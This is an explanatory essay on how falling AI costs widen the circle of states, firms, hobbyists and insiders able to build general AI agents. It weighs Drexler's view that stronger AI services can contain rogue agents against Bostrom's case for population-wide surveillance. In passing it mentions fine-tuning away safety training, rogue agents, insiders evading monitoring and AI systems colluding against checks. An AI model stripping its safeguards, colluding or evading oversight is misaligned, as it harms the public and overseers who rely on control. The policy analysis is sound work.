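# Falling AI costs and the growing number of actors able to build general AI agents

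## What it takes to build a general AI agent, and who can do it

A general AI agent plans and acts over many steps toward open-ended goals, across many kinds of task, with little human supervision. A few years ago, building one took the resources of a leading AI company. Since then, prices have fallen, developers have published models that anyone can download, free agent software has spread, and training methods have become more efficient, so more states, firms and individuals can build such agents each year. Under an older AI safety proposal, people would meet most of their needs with AI systems that each do a limited job, and would use the best of those systems to keep dangerous agents in check. The growing number of actors able to build general agents raises the question of how much enforcement this proposal would require.

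### Agents and services

An AI service performs a bounded task on request and then stops. The definition on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, bounds the task's results, resources and time. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) uses the example of translation, in which a system receives text, returns it in another language, and stops. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but Drexler argued that this knowledge alone would not make the system act strategically.

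An agent can also be given a goal with no set end point, such as running a business. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the researchers told the model that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular goods from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic later opened more shops in New York and London, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within about a year.

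A model that can run a shop as an agent can also translate letters as a service. Much of the difference lies in the task it is given and the software around it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without its user, separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent that must ask before each action has little autonomy. Enforcers therefore can't tell from inspecting the model alone whether its owner means to run it as a service or as an agent.

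The services-based strategy is to meet the demand for advanced AI with many bounded services, so that few people have a reason to build an open-ended agent. Some people will still build one, and some of those agents will be rogue, meaning that no accountable operator controls them or that their operator uses them to do harm. Strong services, above all security services, would then contain the rogue agents. Drexler thought this was possible even with superhuman agents.

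### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the network examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Anyone who has the file of finished weights can copy the model and, with enough chips, run it.

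Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Later stages shape how the model behaves. Fine-tuning trains it further on a comparatively small set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and be harmless assistants. Safety training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, belongs largely to these later stages, so someone who has the model's weights can try to undo it with more fine-tuning.

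Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay as they are, and every answer uses some computing power.

### What goes into an agent

A general AI agent needs a capable model, computing power to run it, a scaffold, someone with the skill to set up the agent, and access to accounts and money.

The model may be closed or open-weight. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface run by its developer or a licensed provider, either of which can cut off their access. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the capability.

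The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. A model alone turns an input into an output. The scaffold gives it a goal, carries out the action it proposes (such as running a command or opening a web page), returns the result and asks for the next step. It also keeps notes so that the model can pick up earlier details. Free scaffolds are easy to find, and the Singapore contributors call OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. A simple scaffold can be enough. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested two fairly small open-weight models on 729 business-software tasks. They succeeded less often than frontier models, but as with the frontier models, a plain command line had an advantage over other interfaces.

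The computing power available for inference limits how long an agent can work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated hacking exercise, The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If two builders use the same model, the one who can pay for longer runs can therefore end up with a considerably stronger agent.

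Skill is harder to measure, but people can write part of it down and pass it on. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on 17 tasks, using instructions for scientific-computing agents that developers had refined with Claude. When the same failure recurred, a developer revised the instructions with Claude's help. Others can then reuse the experts' work as a set of files, although in this study an expert was still there to fix the instructions.

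*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's agents usually depend on a human sponsor for accounts, computing power and means of payment. It lists the running costs: model calls, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. Anyone who can revoke the credentials or shut down the process can stop such an agent, but enforcers would first have to find the sponsor or the host.

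### Training a model, adapting one and running one

"Building AI" can mean training a frontier model from scratch, adapting an existing model, or running an existing model as an agent. Estimates of how many actors can build AI are wrong when these meanings are confused.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At the end of 2025, five leading developers were each using the equivalent of roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Those figures cover research, training and serving customers combined.

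Few organisations are in this position. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had listed 33 models from twelve developers that had probably taken at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. *RSI Arena* (2026), a trial in autumn 2026 in which AI agents trained other models, included what it called frontier models from ten companies, six of them Chinese. The two lists together contain seventeen developers. Some of these have fallen behind and a few of the trial's entrants were lighter models, so one to two dozen organisations is a fair estimate.

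Lawmakers have tried to define this group by the amount of computation used in training. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the legal news site JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it has become harder to defend, because a developer can evidently reach the frontier while staying below California's threshold. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, though the largest may have taken more.

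Adapting a model is far cheaper. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models for about $10,000, not counting pretraining. Adapting a model can also take little data. For *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), researchers trained an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to plan for a robot agent. They used 45 practice tasks and no human demonstrations, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A university group or a small company can afford work on this scale, so the number of capable actors is at least in the thousands.

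Running a model as an agent requires no training, and the hardware needed depends on the model. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a comparison of people and AI agents at taking software apart, sorts open-weight models into those that fit on a single graphics chip, those that need several, and the largest, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which need large-scale accelerators. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) used one to eight H100s for each open-weight model and ran up to eight agents at once. A pretraining run uses tens of thousands of chips, more than a thousand times as many. Builders of agents don't have to own chips, since hosting companies rent out access to the same open-weight models.

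Plenty of hardware for this exists outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and the United Nations University (UNU), drawing on Stanford's AI Index, gives a world total of 17.1 million. The remaining 11 million would be enough for more than a million eight-chip machines. Most of that capacity is surely used for other work, so the figure shows only that a shortage of chips would not keep the number of agents small. Even more people could run agents on closed models. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, who are limited by skill, money and the provider's rules. Millions of people could therefore run some kind of agent, though far fewer could run a strong one for long.

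### Four kinds of builder

A builder here is anyone who can assemble and run a general agent, whether or not they trained the model. Builders fall into four classes.

States have money, legal authority over the companies on their territory, and security services that can work in secret, but most lack a frontier developer and the chips to support one. According to UNU, American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, and the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Every state depends on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips. A mid-ranking state is therefore more likely to adapt and run other people's models than to train its own, although Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, appears on Epoch AI's list.

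Firms have staff, customers, bank accounts and a legal identity, so they can easily give an agent access to real systems. Most do not control the model their agents run on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied 20 deployed agents in detail. Seventeen ran on closed frontier models, and the other three used open-source models because of cost or regulation. The teams using expensive models said the bills were negligible compared with the wages of the experts whose work the agents did. Firms that use closed models are easy to supervise, because the supplier knows who they are and can cut off their access.

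Hobbyists and small groups are by far the most numerous class of actor and the hardest to count. They can download models and scaffolds for free and rent chips by the hour, and nobody has to approve their plans. Qu and colleagues note that some OpenClaw users have already set agents to trading and freelance work. Small groups usually lack the money for long runs on the largest models, and often lack the skill to get an agent working again when it fails.

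Insiders are people within a leading developer, or within a company that hosts its models, who can reach systems the public has not seen. They may have the best model, a good scaffold, ample chips and expert knowledge. They lack permission to use these for their own ends, and colleagues or monitoring software may detect it if they try. People outside the company would struggle to notice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what goes on in AI laboratories, and proposes that the company publish how well it oversees its own agents and give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Controls on chip sales or downloads do not stop an insider, who already has access to both the chips and the weights.

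### Four views of what follows

Drexler thinks stronger services can outmatch rogue agents, in which case the number of builders matters less than the lead that defenders hold. Others think that once enough people can do catastrophic harm, only surveillance of whole populations could stop all of them. A third group wants to keep the number of builders small by restricting access to inputs that few suppliers control, such as advanced chips and unreleased weights. A fourth expects people to get around those restrictions and would rather have society adapt by hardening its systems and preparing to recover from attacks. The Singapore contributors partly agree with this last group, since they still want prevention but do not think it can be relied on alone once a model's weights are public.

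These views differ on facts as well as values. The factual questions include how quickly a given capability becomes cheap, how soon after its first appearance outsiders can obtain it, whether the same progress strengthens defenders faster than attackers, and whether governments can still control any chokepoint when an agent fits on eight chips. Another is whether a tenfold increase in the number of builders would increase the work of enforcement tenfold, by more, or hardly at all.

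## The view that stronger AI services can outmatch rogue agents

Eric Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when many AI safety researchers expected the first very powerful AI to be a single agent that improved itself until nobody could oppose it. Drexler expected powerful AI services to come first. Developers were already automating AI research task by task, and he saw no reason why tools that build better tools should need goals of their own. Anyone who later built a dangerous agent would release it into a world where others already had AI of similar strength.

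Much of the argument depends on what counts as a "superpower". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for abilities, such as hacking or social manipulation, that might let a superintelligent agent take over the world. Drexler pointed out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent could be a far better hacker than any human and still lack a hacking superpower if network defenders had systems as good as the agent and more of them.

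### What a prepared world would have

Drexler did not think that good services would make the world safe automatically. He listed four things that people would have to do:

1. Before any real attack, run contests in which AI systems design attacks and defences. The simulations should lean towards the attackers in the kinds of attack they allow, and the defenders should get whatever resources they need to block those attacks with a wide margin.
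2. Install the resulting security services early, with more computing power and equipment than they are likely to need.
3. Keep up enough surveillance to put a reliable upper limit on the physical threat that any untrusted actor could pose.
4. Keep up physical security measures that stop threats before they mature.

The surveillance is aimed at physical capabilities. A powerful model on a private computer would concern the enforcers mainly if it could get access to laboratories, weapons or machinery. Drexler thought well-designed security measures could be milder than crude ones, which might require strict limits on what people may own. For attacks on software, he pointed instead to operating systems that already have mathematical proofs of security. But such proofs cover small pieces of core software, and most computers run a great deal of unverified code.

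Drexler argued that defenders could prepare for dangerous agents first, without opposition, and with far larger resources. His argument did not depend on powerful AI being scarce. He estimated that a machine performing 10^15 operations a second, about what one H100 chip can do, probably exceeds the basic functional capacity of a human brain. He also conceded that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents and could strengthen bad actors.

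Events have not followed that order. By 2026 people were already running general agents in large numbers, and no government had installed defences on the scale he described. The argument could still hold, because today's agents fall well short of the superintelligent ones he had in mind. But defenders have to prepare while attackers are already using agents against them.

In his later essays, Drexler wrote more about how states might get to a prepared world. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) addressed the danger that surveillance poses to the people under it and proposed structured transparency, in which technical and legal controls let an overseer learn one agreed fact, such as whether a state is keeping to an arms treaty, without seeing everything else. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, published that December, he suggested that rival states deploy defensive systems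 together and verify what the others are doing. He wanted governments to have contingency plans ready, not to change strategy at once. His case came to depend more on cooperation between states, because a country that builds strong defences alone can look as if it is preparing to attack.

### Why falling costs also help the leaders

If AI keeps getting cheaper, rogue agents will keep getting stronger, and it might seem that defenders must lose their lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, showed why this does not follow. They describe training as two conversions:

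p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money invested in training, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance, p. Performance is something researchers can measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing working code, and it may appear suddenly as performance rises.

Each year, the same money buys more computation, and better algorithms get more performance out of the same amount of computation. If $1 million buys a performance of 50 this year, on some arbitrary scale, it might buy 60 next year. This is the performance effect. Since performance rises with spending, anyone who still wants only 50 can then get it for less than $1 million, which is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier of a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

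Pilz and colleagues then consider a large investor, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At the start, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". The large investor reaches it first, then the medium-sized one, then the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model, perhaps with a further capability that the other two lack. The access effect has brought X within reach of all three, while the performance effect has kept the large investor ahead.

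How long the others take to reach X after the leader depends on their relative budgets and the rate of improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, together making training about 3.9 times more efficient each year. If budgets stay constant, the delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, divided by the logarithm of 3.9. A firm with a hundredth of the leader's budget would therefore reach X about 3.4 years after the leader, and an individual with a ten-thousandth would reach it about 6.7 years after.

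Those delays apply only to people who train their own models from scratch. Pilz and colleagues note that others can rent, download or steal a model. Open-weight models are not far behind the leading closed ones, so defenders should plan on a lead of months over anyone who can run a large downloaded model.

### Whether defenders can use the lead

The defender's lead depends on the attacker. It is largest against individuals with little computing power, and much smaller against an authoritarian state or an irresponsible company that can train models close to the frontier. Where the models are nearly equal, a defender with more chips can still run more copies, or run them faster. This is an important part of the case for defence, because an attacker who downloads a model still needs computing power to run it at scale.

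Defenders also need time, and they may lose some of it at the start. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until after the model is widely available. Engineers then have to build a defence, and the owners of vulnerable systems have to install it. An AI system might find and fix a flaw in hospital software within hours, but a six-month lead does not protect a hospital that takes a year to install the fix.

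The leading companies may not use their best models to defend against rogue agents. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to pay for defensive tools or set up joint projects. Some tools would need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates its own risks. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private messages. Even a country with the world's strongest models could reasonably decide not to use them this way.

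### Fields where being ahead helps little

In some fields, a better model may not be enough to defend against an attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of proteins, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. The attacker needs one design that works, while the defender has to identify the toxic agent, develop a treatment and get it to patients.

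The assumption that the largest investors meet each danger first is also weaker in biology. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same period. Many groups could train a specialised model of that size. Controlling the physical inputs may therefore be a better defence, for instance by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

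Performance ceilings are a more general difficulty for this view. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer who spends a thousand times more on the problem gains almost nothing. As the leaders approach a ceiling, falling costs improve their performance less (the performance effect) but still bring the same capabilities within reach of others (the access effect), who catch up. Defenders might still have more computing power, but whether they can stop an attack then depends mostly on whether the field favours attack or defence.

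Defenders must also be able to control their own AI. If the most capable models are hard to control, using them for security is dangerous, but a careful developer who holds one back may lose its lead as cheaper training lets others build similar models. Drexler suggested that people could have many different AI systems propose plans and criticise one another's work, under conditions that make it hard for them to collude. He later wrote an essay on the subject, "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. This approach reduces the need to trust any single system, but someone still has to maintain the conditions that make collusion hard, including during an attack.

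### Whether cheap models converge on the best

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the lead itself will shrink. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Their measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and they use a formula that earlier researchers fitted to the results of real training runs:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

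C is the effective computation used in training, meaning the number of operations, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The loss stays above 1.7 however large C becomes. The exponent is small, so doubling C removes only about 10 percent of the loss above 1.7.

Better hardware and algorithms increase the meek developer's C by 3.9-fold a year. The leader has the same advantages and also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its C grows 14-fold. If C₀ is the computation that both start with, the gap in loss after t years is:

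1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

The gap starts at zero and widens at first, but both terms are shrinking towards zero, so the gap must eventually shrink too. With these numbers, it peaks after a little over three years. After ten years it is less than half its peak, even though the leader is spending about $340 million on a training run, 340,000 times as much as its rival. The timing is uncertain, since an older estimate of the exponent puts the peak at about ten years.

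The paper's evidence is thin. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly narrowed the gap with the best models on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But when the researchers grouped models by size instead of price, the gap seemed steady or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

A larger problem is that a small difference in loss may matter a great deal. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) showed that how much it matters depends on what one measures. If one model fails on 1 percent of steps and another on 0.1 percent, they get similar scores on a test of single steps, 99 and 99.9 percent. But on a long task in which every step has to go right, the weaker model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while the stronger one has an even chance of completing 693.

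They proved that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, the gap between the leader and the meek developer eventually closes. On a measure with no upper limit, provided performance grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only if that growth is slower than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is itself extremely slow. Measures such as the length of task a model can complete grow much faster, so the leader stays ahead on them as long as it keeps outspending the others at an exponential rate.

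Both kinds of measure matter for rogue agents. Some harms, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, require only a certain level of skill. Once cheap models reach that level, the existence of better models does not help much. Fogelson and colleagues mention that a budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. The phone would still lose to a much stronger chess engine. A rogue agent attacking unprotected people is like the phone playing the champion, because it only has to be good enough to beat humans. If a stronger AI is guarding the target, the agent has to beat that AI. Drexler's argument therefore works best when defenders use their stronger systems to guard potential victims, and poorly when they merely own such systems.

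### Whether leaders can stay ahead by spending more

One reply to the convergence argument is that leading AI developers keep raising their investment. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Such spending can widen the lead for years.

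This reply does not refute Gundlach and colleagues, however, because their equation already has the leader's budget growing 3.6-fold every year. Faster growth makes the gap in loss larger and brings its peak forward, but the gap still closes afterwards. The reply is much stronger for abilities with no upper limit. Even there, the leaders' revenue has to grow fast enough to pay for the computation, and the follow-up paper does not assume that it always will.

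Secrecy may protect a lead better than money does. The calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, but leading developers now publish few details of their methods. Anthropic reached the frontier while staying below California's computation threshold, which fits the idea that know-how accounts for a good part of the current lead. If outsiders improve more slowly, convergence takes longer, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that it still happens on measures with an upper limit unless shared progress stops completely.

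Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window". While it lasts, regulators can concentrate on a few companies, and trusted organisations can work out safety procedures before the same abilities become common. They add that the window lets a small group gather power. The services-based strategy would use this time to install defences, because a leader that widens the gap without installing them mostly benefits itself.

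### What enforcement would involve

On this view, the authorities do not have to stop everyone who builds an agent. Drexler hoped for law that would be effective while restricting people as little as possible. The authorities could leave alone someone whose agent trades shares or runs an online shop. They would look for agents that were doing harm or gathering the means to do it, cut off those agents' access to computers, money and equipment, and keep strengthening the defenses of likely targets.

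Companies would do some of this work. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud providers check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. An agent on privately owned hardware would escape those checks, so enforcers would have to detect it from its activity, such as network traffic, payments or attempts to buy materials.

The workload would then depend more on the number of attacks and how well the targets were protected than on the number of builders. That is a considerable advantage if nearly all builders are harmless, but some attacks succeed before anyone contains them. Banks tolerate this with card fraud, but a single failure to contain an engineered pathogen could be catastrophic. Where AI favours the attacker this heavily, Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to restrict the spread of the capability.

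## The view that many builders would require surveillance of whole populations

If a single attack could kill hundreds of millions of people, the authorities would have to stop every attacker beforehand, without knowing who the attackers were. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that this could mean watching everybody.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

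Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom supposes that anyone could make a bomb from a battery, a metal object and some glass. Szilard could try to keep this secret, but other physicists would discover it too. A government could ban nuclear research, but the researchers would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. Meanwhile a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen. Even in what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors live with informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring.

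The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

1. Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
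2. Limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. People and states want many different things, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers several ways to reduce the risk. He favours slowing some dangerous lines of research, but thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. Since nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, he suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual" (the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves) might cut the risk from easy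 mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent.

The remaining options are policing and governance. States would have to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Some global authority would have to make every state do this, because an attacker in one unpoliced country could start a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

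### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the recording. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers.

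Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not a forecast or an estimate based on the cost of devices, data storage and staff. He adds that the system might even save money at that price by reducing crime and the need for courts and prisons.

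Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. He also warns that political progress might end permanently if a bad ideology captured a world government. He claims only that the possibility of black balls is an additional reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

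He also mentions milder versions. Only people on a list of suspects might have to wear the tag, or a government might build the system and leave it mostly switched off. But a later government could switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

### How the risk grows with the number of builders

Suppose that each of N builders has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that they act independently. One builder causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all N cause none with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore:

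1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million, the results are:

| Builders (N) | Risk in one year | Time until the risk reaches 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 percent | about 69,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | about 690 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63 percent | about 8 months |

As long as the risk is small, it grows roughly in proportion to N. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), by the physician John Sotos, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many people can destroy it. If a million people could do so, p would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1 percent over ten years. Sotos thought this might be impossible, given human nature.

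Nobody has measured p, and N is much smaller than the number of people who can run an agent, because Sotos counts only those who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. The designs of nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, yet he estimates that only about two people could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Better defences reduce N further.

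Some builders will be more dangerous than others. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) showed that an actor with three times the usual annual chance of causing a catastrophe counts as three ordinary actors. By the same reasoning, an actor with a 5 percent annual chance counts as about 50,000 actors with a one-in-a-million chance. Authorities who could find the few most dangerous builders would remove most of the risk while barely changing the number of builders, but they might have to monitor everyone to find them.

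The assumption of independence fails in several ways. Many agents run on copies of the same few open-weight models, so one flaw could affect thousands of them at once. If a million agents all failed together or not at all, the yearly risk would be only one in a million, but a failure would involve every agent. Builders also influence one another. Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea, while a near miss might lead governments to tighten security.

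Uncertainty about p also matters, because it applies to all builders at once. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no builder can cause a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that each has a one in 100,000 probability of causing one each year. The average probability per builder is still one in a million, but the first-year risk from a million builders is 10 percent, instead of the 63 percent it would be if p were known to be one in a million. The formula is therefore better at showing how quickly the danger grows, if it exists, than at estimating how large it is.

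Some of the risk comes from people who mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of altruists who can each take an action that affects the others. If each follows their own judgement, the action will happen more often than is best for the group. With many builders, the one who releases an agent may be the one who most underestimates its dangers, and police looking for signs of malice would miss that person.

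### Whether general agents fit the argument

Bostrom's case for watching individuals applies to technologies that make mass destruction easy. If a single attack would do more damage, his case applies even when the attack is somewhat harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

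A general agent that trades shares or runs a shop is easy to set up, but it does not come close to being this dangerous. An agent would be dangerous enough if it let one person make something like the pathogen, perhaps by doing the work of the other four team members. A weaker agent could also be dangerous enough if hundreds of people could each use one to do as much damage as destroying a city.

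The harm an agent can do depends as much on what it can access as on how intelligent it is. Sotos points out that Stalin could have a million people killed in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and that he could not have done it in Switzerland with the same brain. Sotos would therefore assume the worst about any intelligence and concentrate on securing the weapons, laboratories and infrastructure it might use. This supports Drexler's plan to monitor physical capabilities. Such measures help less against attacks that need only ordinary things, such as an internet connection and persuasive messages.

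Other dangers from agents fall into other categories of Bostrom's scheme, where watching the population is less useful. Thousands of firms might save money by supervising their agents badly, and together do a great deal of damage. Bostrom's comparable case is a much worse version of global warming, in which the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards and it does not matter if a few escape. He also describes a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer must choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. The remedy is an agreement between the competitors. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could even make conflict between states worse.

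Surveillance of people can also miss what AI agents do. Bostrom notes that officers in his panopticon would not need to break encryption, because they could see everything people type and have on their screens. But someone can give an agent one harmless-looking instruction and leave it to work for days on a rented server, so the officers would have to monitor the servers too.

### Objections and replies

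Some critics doubt that the world is becoming vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical of the trend and warned against relying too much on governance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, used the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the opposing view that technologies that make catastrophe nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear. He observed that many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. He added that hardly anyone before the 1930s suspected that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city. Bostrom can therefore reply that not knowing of any such technologies is weak evidence that there are none.

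A more common objection is that governments would abuse the system. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein, who found that even democracies with robust oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. The issue became a public dispute in early 2026. According to the Boston radio station WBUR (2026), Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance, and the defence secretary attacked the company as "woke AI". OpenAI signed a deal with the defence department. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post on the affair, proposed that AI companies track mass surveillance as a risk, as they do cyberattacks and bioweapons.

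Bostrom's answer is structured transparency, which Drexler later took up. In Bostrom's version, several independent parties must also approve any use of the system. Feldstein's finding counts against this proposal, since some of the programmes he studied had strong oversight. Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times could prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. That is possible, but a panicked government could equally take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

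Tyranny might also last much longer than it has in the past. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and lie detection among the technologies that could help a regime stay in power for an extremely long time, but notes that surveillance could also stop bioterrorists and coup plotters. This is a serious problem for Bostrom because he sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction. A civilisation can recover from losing 15 percent of its people but may not recover from a permanent tyranny. His case for surveillance is strongest for attacks that could kill nearly everyone or would keep happening.

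The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance stopped nine out of ten attackers but oppression made ten times as many people want to attack, just as many would get through. Ćirković has no measurements of the effect's size, and his main example is fictional. He accepts that an unlucky world might need something like the panopticon, but would first try to map which technologies are dangerous and to reduce the appeal of totalitarian movements.

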